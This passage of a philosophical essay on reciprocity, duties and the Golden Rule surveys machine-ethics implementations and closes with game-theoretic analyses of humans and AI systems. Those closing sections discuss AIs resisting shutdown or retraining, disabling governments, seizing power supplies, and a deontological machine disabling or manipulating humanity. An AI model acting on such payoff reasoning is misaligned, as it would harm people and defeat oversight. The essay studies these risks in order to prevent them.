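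Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Eva Kittay thinks Rawls overlooked how much everybody depends on others at some point in life. Henry Richardson argues that Rawls could drop the assumption of full cooperation, because his main arguments do not need a premise about reciprocity. Martha Nussbaum replies that the theory would then hardly be a contract theory. Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, reads Rawls as basing claims to justice on being a person, and as requiring a contribution only from people able to make one. On Stark's reading, contributing is a duty that people have once they are members of society. A requirement to contribute would exclude disabled people only if it were a condition of becoming a member.

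Two later philosophers in the Kantian tradition use reciprocity to explain what respecting a person involves. Christine Korsgaard, in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (1992), argues that holding someone responsible means treating her as a person, who can act for reasons and answer for what she does. When Ana finds Ben's box empty, she could simply leave hers empty until his behaviour improves, but that would be like adjusting a faulty machine. She would treat him as an equal if she instead asked him to explain himself and accepted that he may ask the same of her.

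Stephen Darwall develops a similar idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), using the example of a man standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry about your pain. Or you might demand that he move, which assumes that you have the authority to do so and that he can recognise that authority. He has the same authority over you. For Darwall, respecting people's dignity means recognising that they can make such demands. If the man refuses to move, you may push him off, but he can still demand that you do not stamp on his foot afterwards.

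Hume's creatures would have full standing on this view, because they can reason and resent how we treat them, even though they are too weak to make us listen. Infants and dogs are harder cases, since they can neither make nor understand a moral demand. Darwall suggests that other people may make demands on their behalf, as trustees do. Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that animals are ends in themselves because things can be good or bad for them, even though they cannot take part in making moral laws. If she is right, mutual accountability describes how to respect people who can answer for themselves, but beings who cannot take part in it may still have worth.

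### Duties that depend on what others did

The other premise, that deontological principles bind us regardless of what others do in return, is also too broad. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), a classic of deontological ethics, the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed gratitude, reparation and keeping promises among our basic duties, along with duties such as not harming people. The four questions help distinguish duties of this kind from mere trade.

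| Principle | What it requires | Why | Toward whom | What releases you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading for future gain | Deal honestly | More trade is likely to follow | Likely trading partners | The end of the trade |
| Gratitude | Acknowledge a kindness and return it if you can | Somebody showed you goodwill | The benefactor | On Kant's view, nothing you can repay |
| Fair play | Do your share in a joint scheme | Others did theirs and you benefited | The other participants | Their failure to do their share |
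| Keeping a promise | Do what you said you would | You gave your word | The person you promised | That person's consent |
| Not stealing | Leave people's belongings alone | They have rights as persons | Everybody | The owner's consent |

Hume noticed that gratitude depends on the past. In the *Enquiry*, he says that indifference towards someone is not always a crime, but becomes one when that person has shown us goodwill. Kant agreed that gratitude is a duty, but he thought that an equal return, which would settle a trade, can never fully discharge it, because the benefactor was kind first.

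Fair play is more controversial. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening for months, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you do not have to give up the day, since people cannot place you under an obligation by giving you things you never asked for. Becker lists this among the contested questions about reciprocity. Someone who agrees with Nozick may still think that people who willingly join the scheme have to take their turn.

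A person can also lose a right through his own actions. If a man attacks Maya with a knife, she may injure him if she has to, and many deontologists would say that he has temporarily lost his right not to be injured. Maya may do no more than her defence requires, so this is only a little like returning harm for harm. If he drops the knife and runs, she may not stab him in retaliation. He also keeps his other rights, so she may not take his wallet. Even Kant, who thought that murderers must die, insisted that the state must not degrade them in carrying out the sentence.

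Hume's account of war is much closer to plain exchange. He wrote in the *Enquiry* that a civilised nation fighting barbarians who observed no rules of war would have to stop observing them too, and make every encounter as bloody as possible for the aggressors. Modern international law rejects this. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can often suspend a treaty if another country seriously breaches it, but it may not suspend provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties. An army may not torture prisoners even if the enemy does. The convention thus treats reciprocity in most treaty obligations as compatible with unconditional duties to protect people.

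### The claim that survives

A narrower version of the argument is much harder to reject:

1. If exchange is the only ground of obligation, nobody owes anything to a person who has given nothing and can give nothing.
2. Some deontological principles state duties that people owe to everyone, including a person like that.
3. So a system in which exchange is the only ground of obligation excludes those principles.

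Intrinsic worth also cannot be a source of duties in such a system, because what a person is would affect what others owe him only if it made him useful or dangerous. The system can still include strictly binding rules, as Gauthier's theory does, and its members may agree to look after somebody helpless, but they would owe this to one another rather than to that person.

Few philosophers have held that all obligations rest on exchange alone. Gauthier comes closest among those discussed here. Hume does not hold this view, because he accepts obligations of humanity. Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society but thinks that any single principle is only one element of justice. A view like his is compatible with rights that people did nothing to earn, such as those that Gewirth tried to derive from agency.

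If reciprocity means equal standing, it already includes duties. A traveller may not take a stranger's purse, because the stranger has the same authority over his belongings as the traveller has over his. Whether the traveller also owes something to an injured dog depends on what gives a being standing, and we cannot determine that from the meaning of "reciprocity".

People who accept reciprocity as one duty among several must still decide how much weight to give it. Suppose that one of the surgeon's patients paid for her medical training years ago, when she was poor. She owes him gratitude and should probably visit him more often than her job requires. But if he needs a kidney, she must not move him ahead of another patient on the waiting list. If repaying benefactors always came first, the other patient's rights would depend on whether the surgeon owed someone else a favour.

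## Machines programmed with the Golden Rule, duties or reciprocity

A hospital might have a computer manage its kidney waiting list so that no surgeon could move a benefactor up it. The programmers could forbid the program to move anyone out of turn, have it work out how each patient would want others to treat him, or let it learn from surgeons' past decisions. If those surgeons had been doing favours, however, the program would learn to do them too.

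Machine ethics studies how to enable machines to act on moral considerations. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 designs detailed enough to build. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) counts 22 of these that use some deontological ethics. Duties appeal to programmers partly because "if this happens, do that" already looks like computer code. The Golden Rule is harder to program because it depends on how the agent would want to be treated, and a machine may not want anything.

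### Teaching the rule by example

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), Bugaj and Goertzel asked how people should raise an early artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities across most tasks. They started from the Golden Rule and wanted people and the machine to follow it towards each other. They objected to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because one of them requires robots to obey humans, which they considered a call for slavery.

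Their version of the rule tells an agent to act in ways it would want others to imitate in comparable situations. They added four more imperatives:

- Act on principles that others can understand.
- Do not expect an agent to follow a principle unless it has seen many examples of it in practice.
- Act on principles you would be happy to see as universal laws.
- Keep your principles roughly consistent with one another.

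The imperatives can conflict. For example, if people had to act only on principles that a two-year-old or a dog could understand, they would often treat both badly. Bugaj and Goertzel therefore wanted machines to balance the imperatives case by case, and to learn how by living among people.

They expected early machines to learn by imitation, as children do, so a machine whose owners lied to it might learn to lie. Microsoft's chatbot Tay later gave this worry some support. As Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) recount in *Taking Principles Seriously*, Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist messages. It began to send racist replies, and Microsoft shut it down.

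If machines copy their owners, however, the owners have a selfish reason to treat them well. Bugaj and Goertzel also mention repayment when they explain why parents should clean a baby's bottom. They say the parents hope the child will look after them in the same way when they are old. Gensler's version of the rule does not depend on this hope. Bugaj and Goertzel's design therefore mixes role reversal with some exchange. Their essay proposes the design but reports no test of it.

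### What the rule would cost to compute

Stenseke asks how many steps a computer would need to apply the Golden Rule and distinguishes three versions of it. Suppose a robot cook in a care home can make four dinners and judges each by ten preferences, such as a liking for salt.

- **Its own preferences.** The robot checks each dinner against what it would like others to serve it. With *n* actions and *p* preferences, it needs about *n* × *p* checks, or 40 here.
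- **Everyone's preferences.** The robot checks each dinner against the preferences of every person affected. With *o* other people, it needs about *n* × *p* × *o* checks. For 30 residents, that is 1,200.
- **Its own way of applying the rule.** The robot applies the rule to its general behaviour as it would want others to apply it to theirs. Stenseke gives no formula for this version, because the cost depends on what the agent is able to do and what it expects of others.

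Stenseke calculates that checking two actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion steps. A modern computer can do that quickly. He points out that it would be harder to learn what 8 billion people prefer.

If the robot consults only its own preferences, it makes the same mistake as the host who served broccoli to a guest who hated it. It does even worse, because it doesn't eat and so has no objection to any dinner. A machine that doesn't mind if people lie to it could likewise conclude that it may lie to them. Programmers could give it a typical person's preferences to consult, but then it would be using somebody else's wishes in place of its own.

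Counting everyone's preferences avoids this problem, but it is closer to the platinum rule than to the Golden Rule. The robot would also need a way to decide between residents who want different dinners. If it weights their preferences by strength and adds them up, it is using Hare's method, which could require a robot surgeon to kill one patient for his organs.

Stenseke suggests that the remaining version would be easy for a completely selfish agent who expects everyone else to be selfish. The agent would not help others, because it would expect no help from them. But this replaces what the agent wants with what it expects, and a traveller who expects nobody to stop for him can still want somebody to. Topel found the same mistake in Ricoeur's translation.

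In 2019, Bussmann and colleagues proposed Empathic Q-learning, which adds role reversal to a program that learns from rewards. The program evaluates situations as if it were in the other agent's position, so its consideration for that agent doesn't depend on getting anything in return. But if it assumes the other agent shares its preferences, it could still do things that agent dislikes, such as serving broccoli to someone who hates it.

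### Finding people's wishes in text

One way to give a machine human wishes is to take them from what people have written. Earlier researchers had sorted words into moral and immoral using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it. In *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, Izzidien and Stillwell (2021) used ALBERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

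They define an act as fair if one would accept it being done to oneself. To test the sentence "the man murdered the security officer", they put the murderer in the victim's position and ask the language model ALBERT to complete "a man would ___ like to be murdered". ALBERT fills in "not", so the act counts as unfair. This is a simple form of role reversal. The sentence doesn't mention what the officer had done for the man or might do for him later.

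They hope this will also help with prejudice. If a text praises harming people because of their race, the model can still check whether the person doing the harm would like the same treatment. This is sensible, but the model's answer also comes from human writing, which may be prejudiced about who minds being harmed.

Punishment poses a problem, as it did for Kant. Given the sentence "The police arrested the hacker", the model is asked whether a hacker would wish to be arrested, and it outputs "never". Izzidien and Stillwell therefore change the question for punishments and ask whether a hacker is happy being hacked. The model again outputs "never", with a probability of 0.44, which they take to show that the arrest is fair.

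This change creates a worse problem. The new question is about the hacker's crime and not about what the police did, so it would get the same answer if the police had beaten him to death. The programmer also has to decide in advance which acts count as punishments. Izzidien and Stillwell illustrate the method with a few sentences and give no accuracy rate, so it is hard to know how often the method gives sensible answers.

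### Writing duties in logic

Kim and colleagues draw the more general lesson from Tay that a machine cannot learn ethics just by observing people, because how people behave does not show how they ought to behave. They propose that philosophers supply the principles and machines use data to find the facts needed to apply them.

They write their principles in quantified modal logic, a notation for statements about what everyone does and what is possible. One of their examples is a thief who sees watches on open display in a shop. His "action plan" consists of his reasons and what he will do because of them:

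- *C*₁: he would like to have an item on display.
- *C*₂: he can get away with stealing it.
- *A*: he steals it.

If *C* stands for both reasons together, the plan of an agent *a* passes their generalization test only if this is true:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The part beginning with ∀x means that everyone who has these reasons acts on them. C(a) ∧ A(a) means that the thief's reasons still apply and that he steals. P means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that the thief can rationally believe it is.

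If everyone who could get away with stealing did so, the shop would install better security and the thief would no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. A machine could check the factual part by, for example, collecting shopkeepers' answers about how they would respond to widespread theft. The same test could stop an ambulance from using its siren on every trip to save time. If all ambulances did that, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time.

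This is a version of Kant's universal-law formula. It does not depend on repayment or on the thief's tastes, so he fails the test even if he would not mind someone stealing from him. But like Kant's formula, it seems to condemn the German civilian who lies to the police to save Jews, at least if one of her reasons is that the police will believe her.

Kim and colleagues also have an autonomy principle, which is closer to the Golden Rule. It forbids a plan if the agent has to believe that it would conflict with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. They argue that if Ana interferes with Ben's plan for certain reasons, Ben could have the same reasons to interfere with hers. By acting on those reasons, she would endorse interference with her own decisions.

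This still permits some use of force. For example, if a woman has decided to cross the road to catch a bus, provided no cars are coming, a bystander may pull her back from a car she has not noticed, because her plan never included walking in front of one.

A harder case is a self-driving car with a pedestrian running in front of it and another car following close behind. The self-driving car must brake, because braking passes the test and failing to brake does not. The driver behind might manage to stop, even if that is improbable, but the car's designer cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape unhurt if the car didn't brake.

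This answer seems right in most such cases, but the test depends only on whether a crash behind is avoidable, not on how likely it is. The car would have to brake even if braking had a 99 per cent chance of killing the family behind. Kim and colleagues also require agents to choose whichever option does the most good among those that pass the other tests, but here only braking passes.

This is only a proposal, and they leave most of the engineering aside. They think the part of a machine that makes ethical decisions has to consist of written rules, although a learning system could supply the facts. This makes the design hard to apply to today's language models, which learn most of their behaviour from examples.

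A machine given written duties must also recognise when they apply. Stenseke reports that checking a plan against a simple deontological standard can take time in proportion to the plan's length, while checking it against utilitarianism can be far harder. But "do not harm others" is easy to apply only when a machine can do few kinds of harm. For a car, it mostly means avoiding collisions. A classroom robot could hurt a child in many ways that nobody had listed, so the surest way for it to obey would be to do nothing.

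### Proving that a machine must respect us

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped to bind machines to morality by a proof instead of a rule. Mathematicians have proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so even the most intelligent machine cannot do it. Kornai wanted to constrain machines' conduct in the same way, using Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all agents. Any artificial general intelligence would act for purposes and reason about them, so the argument, if sound, should apply to it.

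The proof would have to be extremely reliable. Kornai estimated that safety from machines that could destroy humanity requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ steps of reasoning. Physicists know most constants of nature to only nine or ten digits. He also documented three serious errors in at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, a rate of at least one in a million. He therefore favoured short proofs that a computer can check.

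Fuenmayor and Benzmüller later produced a machine-checked version of Gewirth's argument. A check like this can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalized, but not that the premises are true. Bernard Williams, for example, could accept every inference in the proof and still deny that needing freedom commits anyone to claiming a right to it.

Ethics also differs from geometry. No machine can square the circle, whatever it believes, but one that ignores Gewirth's conclusion will at worst contradict itself and may still get what it wants. Kornai acknowledged that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with contradictions all the time. He also worried that machines might not recognise humans as agents who deserve protection, since humans so often fail to respect one another.

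If Kornai's plan worked, the machine would have a duty in a fairly full sense, because it would owe people respect regardless of what they did for it. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, doubts that programmed machines can have duties in that sense. Wright thinks we can program a machine to do what is right, but not to freely choose it because it is right, as Kant's idea of autonomy requires.

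Wright still thinks machines should treat people as Kant would. Suppose a patient fears pain and so refuses a treatment that she knows would be good for her. A machine that tries to satisfy her preferences over her whole life might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and manipulate her into having it. A machine built as Wright proposes would first respect her refusal and then help her overcome her fear. This protects her better than Hare's method might, since his method counts what she would prefer if she were prudent.

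### Programs that learn to cooperate

Other researchers have let programs learn moral behaviour by playing games. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of programs play three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The programs learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually does more of whatever earns it the most reward. They received moral rewards, some based on the consequences of an action and others on norms.

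Tennant and colleagues show one version of the game in which players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each program receives both players' previous moves as input before it chooses. The programs' behaviour depends heavily on which moral reward the researchers add to these points.

Suppose a program's reward is the sum of both players' points, as in Hare's version of the Golden Rule. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, so the program always cooperates, even with a selfish partner that defects in every round.

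Suppose instead that the program keeps its own points but loses 3 only when it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Defecting always earns it 1 point more than cooperating, so the penalty outweighs the gain. A program that considers only the current round will therefore cooperate after its partner cooperates and defect after its partner defects, as tit for tat does after its first move.

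A reward like this turns a norm of reciprocity into something like a duty. The program loses the 3 points even if its partner will never play again, so its reason to cooperate does not depend on any future return. It does depend on what the partner has already done, as duties of gratitude and fair play do. That leaves several kinds of people unprotected:

- Someone whose last defection was an accident, like Ben when his eggs fell off his bicycle.
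- Someone who cannot cooperate, such as an infant or an unconscious stranger.
- Anyone outside the game, such as the customers of two firms that cooperate to keep prices high.

A penalty prevents defection only while the reward for defecting is small enough. With a penalty of 3, if the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 7, the program gets 4 after the penalty and only 3 for cooperating, so it defects. A deontological constraint would rule out defecting regardless of the gain.

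Moral programs can also change how others behave. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), programs with different moral and selfish rewards learned together, and some of the moral ones steered selfish ones towards cooperation. A selfish program that learns to cooperate this way does so because cooperating increases its own reward, as in Axelrod's account of cooperation.

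### Language models trained on moral rewards

Researchers have since applied these methods to language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several similar games. This is encouraging, but a model that cooperates in these games may still agree to help someone cheat a customer.

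*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used Alger and Weibull's idea of *Homo moralis*, a person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike. The researchers worked out which choices such a person would make in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. They then trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make those choices and another to make a selfish person's choices. The moral version copies someone who cares about more than repayment but will still cheat if the reward is large enough, so the copying does not give the model a duty.

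Training a model to cooperate can also make it easier to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which put models into games where the moral choice and the profitable one differ, cites earlier studies that found this. Axelrod criticized the Golden Rule for the same reason. As with Flanders and Simpson's ladders, the rule may allow a model to stop helping a cheat, but a model that has learned only to cooperate may not learn to do so.

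Other researchers have trained models on moral reasoning instead of moves in a game. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a language model for reasoning about dilemmas in either a utilitarian or a deontological way, then tested it on dilemmas unlike those in its training. Utilitarian training raised the model's score for utilitarian reasoning from about 0.21 to 0.96. Deontological training raised its score for deontological reasoning from about 0.21 to only 0.66, and the model still scored 0.27 for utilitarian reasoning. Training on virtue ethics worked less well.

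It is unclear why duties were harder to teach than utilitarianism. One possible reason is that utilitarians need only one principle, whereas deontologists have several and often disagree about which matters most. A high score shows that the model gives reasons of a certain kind, but not that it would keep to a constraint when breaking it would help with a task.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tested what agents do. In simulated rescues, each agent had to save a particular victim and could save others on the way, and a rule required it to avoid hazards. The researchers compared five designs:

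- An amoral agent that cared only about its assigned task.
- A utilitarian agent.
- A deontic agent, which corrected any plan that would break the rule.
- An agent that combined utilitarian reasoning with the rule.
- A "dutiful" agent, which also kept to the rule but helped other victims only if it could still save the one assigned to it.

Only the amoral and utilitarian agents broke the rule. The deontic agent obeyed it and still completed 81 per cent of its assigned rescues, compared with 73 per cent for the amoral agent, perhaps because hazards had delayed or stopped the amoral agent.

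The agent that combined utilitarian reasoning with the rule saved more victims than either the utilitarian or the deontic agent, but it completed relatively few of its assigned rescues because it would abandon its own victim if it could do more good elsewhere. The dutiful agent tended to help others only if it could still complete its assigned rescue. The agents' behavior did not depend on victims giving anything back, so they come closer to having duties than a program that is penalized for defecting. But the researchers chose the rule, and a rule about hazards is much easier to check than a rule against using people merely as means.

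### Whether a dutiful machine would be safe

A powerful machine might still be dangerous even if researchers could give it any duties they liked. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that behaving morally and behaving safely are different. He calls a machine morally aligned if plausible moral rules largely guide its behavior, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. He thinks safety should come first when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible, partly because human extinction is irreversible and partly because we may be wrong about which moral rules are correct.

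His main example starts from a common deontological belief, that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. He sets out an argument that a machine with this belief might accept:

1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
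4. The expected benefits of life to a child are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having a child is wrong.

Suppose the machine counts a harm ten times as heavily as a benefit of the same size. Most people would consider a life with eight units of pleasure for every unit of pain a good one, but the machine would score it 8 − 10, or −2, which implies that parents should not have a child who would live it.

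Deontologists can reply that even if having children were wrong, it would not follow that anyone may kill people to prevent it. On the usual view, a constraint limits what each agent may do itself, and does not require it to reduce wrongdoing by others. D'Alessandro agrees that a machine that followed this view presumably would not kill everyone, but he thinks it could threaten humanity in two other ways.

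The machine might predict that people will use it, or a modified copy of it, to create enormous numbers of new people, for example by settling other planets. Some philosophers think we should commit a smaller wrong now if only that would stop us from committing a much larger one later. A machine that followed this view might disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today to avoid helping to create 10²³ more. Many deontologists would dispute the view and say that a surgeon may not kill one patient now even to stop herself from killing five next year.

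The other danger is that a machine could keep all its own duties, still prefer a world in which nobody else did wrong, and try to persuade people to stop having children, perhaps starting with a few powerful leaders. This is harder to rule out, because deontologists usually allow honest persuasion. They forbid manipulation, but D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and extremely skilful argument.

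He also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that deontologists should do as little as possible, so a machine that accepted it would hardly do anything. Even a trip to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive their children, and so which children are born. Those children will suffer some harms, which the shopper has helped to cause. If she stays at home, other children will be born and suffer, but she will only have allowed those harms.

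Charlotte Unruh replied in 2023 that when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The shopper has not raised anyone's risk, so she can go out. D'Alessandro agrees, but the reply does not directly answer his argument about having children. A deontologist could reject that argument too, by denying that giving a child a life with some pain in it always harms her.

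Some deontologists deny that harms to different people add up, and D'Alessandro thinks their views would be even less safe. On one such view, a machine that had to choose between losing half of humanity and losing everyone should toss a coin weighted by the number of people it could save, which would give it a one-in-three chance of choosing extinction.

A machine that followed the Golden Rule as Paul Christiano does would reach almost the opposite conclusion about children, because most people are glad to be alive. It might try to create as many happy people as it could. This supports D'Alessandro's more general point that a plausible moral theory can have alarming results when a powerful machine follows it without doubt or common sense. He accepts that some moral rules could produce safe behaviour, and he does not think research on moral machines is pointless.

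One solution is to add safety rules that override the machine's other duties, such as a ban on killing people. D'Alessandro argues that almost every act has some chance of killing somebody, so a total ban would leave the machine unable to act. Programmers could instead forbid only acts whose risk is above some limit. But the machine would then need a way to choose when every option is over the limit, for instance between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

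They could tell the machine to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths in such cases. That would settle this example, but the limit would still be hard to set. Suppose they allow any act with at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If the machine performs a million acts at that limit, and the risks are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person without breaking the rule.

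## Reciprocity between humans and more capable AI systems

Programmers can choose a machine's duties and risk limits only while they control it. If AI systems became much more capable than people, we might be unable to overrule them and might have nothing they wanted. We would resemble the creatures Hume imagined, who can reason and resent mistreatment but cannot make anyone regret it. Our safety would depend partly on whether the machines had any reason to treat us well besides what we could give them or do to them.

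### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that exchange could protect humans for longer than we might expect, but only if the law changes. They consider AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can plan ahead, and have goals at least somewhat different from ours. Such a system could do enormous damage, but it could also lose a war against humanity.

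Current law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, just as software firms replace other faulty products. The system then has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would side with the company, the system also has a reason to disable them.

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a two-player game. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

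| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

These are Ana and Ben's payoffs multiplied by a thousand, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But a successful attack ends the game, so the victim cannot retaliate later. Threatening to punish AIs for attacking would not help either, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose.

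The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be deleted may fail

One possible remedy is to forbid people to delete AIs or change their goals, while still letting owners make them work. In the model, humans can then exploit AIs or leave them alone, and AIs can obey or attack. If humans exploit and AIs obey, humans get 3,500 and AIs get 1,500. Exploited AIs obey because attacking would get them only 1,000, and humans exploit obedient AIs because leaving them alone would get humans only 3,000.

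However, this peace depends on humans treating the AIs badly. If humans left them alone instead, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by staying peaceful. Axelrod's worry about unconditional cooperation also applies, at least if the AIs care only about their own payoffs.

The arrangement also depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose humans could get only 3,999, not 5,000, by attacking AIs that did not resist. To keep the peace, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of that amount and keep more than 3,000, but those shares add up to more than 3,999. The AIs also have reason to doubt that humans will keep their promise, because whatever the AIs gain comes at humans' expense.

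### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who injure them. They do not think humans and AIs could simply sign a contract not to fight, because a fight might leave no court to enforce it. Courts could, however, enforce an agreement in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

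Without a court to enforce the deal, exchanging a vaccine for computing time is another prisoner's dilemma, in which a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. If there is a court, the victim can sue, and in the model both parties then get 2. Both get 3 if they keep their word, so neither has a reason to cheat. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could take its earnings. It needs the right to sue for injuries as well, because otherwise people could force it into bad bargains by threatening to destroy it.

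Each exchange of trade earns each side only three points, while a surprise attack brings 5,000. But trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001 points. Peace is then worth more than even a successful attack, as long as nobody knows in advance which exchange will be the last.

This calculation ignores the possibility that trade will stop. Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to later exchanges would generally just mean that more of them were needed. That is true only if later exchanges still carry enough weight. If *w* is again the chance of another round, the expected value of trade is 3/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *w* is above 0.9994. If *w* is 0.99, trade is worth 300, which is less than attacking is worth, no matter how many rounds are possible. If each exchange were worth 300 points instead of 3, *w* would need to be above only 0.94.

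Each side also has to trust the other, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Suppose continued trade is worth *V* to each side, and an AI thinks there is a probability *t* that humans will trade and not attack. Trading gives the AI *tV* on average, and attacking gives it 5,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*). Trading is better when

*t* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

The AI has to be about 99.9 per cent sure that humans will trade if *V* is 5,001, but only 50 per cent sure if *V* is 6,000 and 10 per cent sure if *V* is 14,000. The 1,667 exchanges therefore make peace possible, but that peace could easily collapse if either side became suspicious. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than attacking, which would make peace more secure. They also recommend granting the rights before any AI is dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have taken, which would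 be evidence that they meant to keep trading.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people may come to like or trust those they trade with, and we can't assume that an AI would.

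### When human work loses its value

The peace would also fail if humans had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but argue that AIs could still have a use for human labour even after they became better than us at every job.

In one example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of legal work. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Betty is worse at the job but has a comparative advantage in it, because Alice gives up more by doing it herself.

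An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its computers for the same reason. If computer chips were its scarcest resource, running repair robots would use chips that could be finding primes, whereas people need no chips to live. But if energy were scarcest, people would compete with the AI for it. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

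In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, someone asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. But comparative advantage means only that both sides can gain from trade. It does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on, or that an AI will gain more by hiring a farmer than by taking his land.

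Humans could also try to ensure that the AIs would lose a lot in a war, for example by preparing to wreck the production of advanced chips. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would be better off agreeing to an even split. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, they could expect 76 per cent and humans only 4. Peace would still be better for both, but humans could not count on much more than 4 per cent. This is close to dividing resources according to threat advantage, which Rawls said was not justice.

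The proposed rights could help AIs become stronger by letting them earn money and buy computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and make their other rights conditional on not increasing their power to harm people. They think the rights would reduce the danger overall. Someone who expects AIs to progress quickly from roughly human abilities to overwhelming power could reasonably disagree, because neither trade nor fear would restrain AIs that powerful.

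### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who Drescher hoped would supply a formal theory of his ideas, objects to relying on reciprocity at all. He argues that people reciprocate because evolution gave them the habit, and that other kinds of minds would not necessarily find it useful. In his view, reciprocity is strategic only under three conditions:

- The agent uses logical decision theory, which, like Drescher's reasoning, takes account of how its choice is connected with other people's predictions.
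- The other party is good enough at predicting agents of that kind.
- The other party has bargaining power.

Humans might be unable to predict a far more capable machine, and might have nothing to bargain with.

One reply in the same discussion was that repeated dealings can give other agents a strategic reason to reciprocate too. For instance, an agent that considers only what its actions cause has a good reason to cooperate with a program playing tit for tat, even though the program makes no predictions. Ana's calculations at the crossroads support this. It is less clear whether this refutes Yudkowsky, because the power to affect someone's future payoffs is arguably a kind of bargaining power.

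The reply is convincing about the first two conditions, but it does not remove the need for bargaining power. In the simple helping game, reciprocity benefits the machine when *w*, the chance of another meeting, is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the machine gives up to help people and *b* is what it gains from their help. As *b* falls towards *c*, the required chance rises towards 1. Once *b* is below *c*, the machine never benefits from helping people in order to get their help, even if the two sides will deal with each other forever.

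Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with a machine valuing reciprocity for its own sake, as some people do. But developers would have to build or train that attitude into the machine rather than rely on intelligence to produce it.

### Keeping the peace and owing protection

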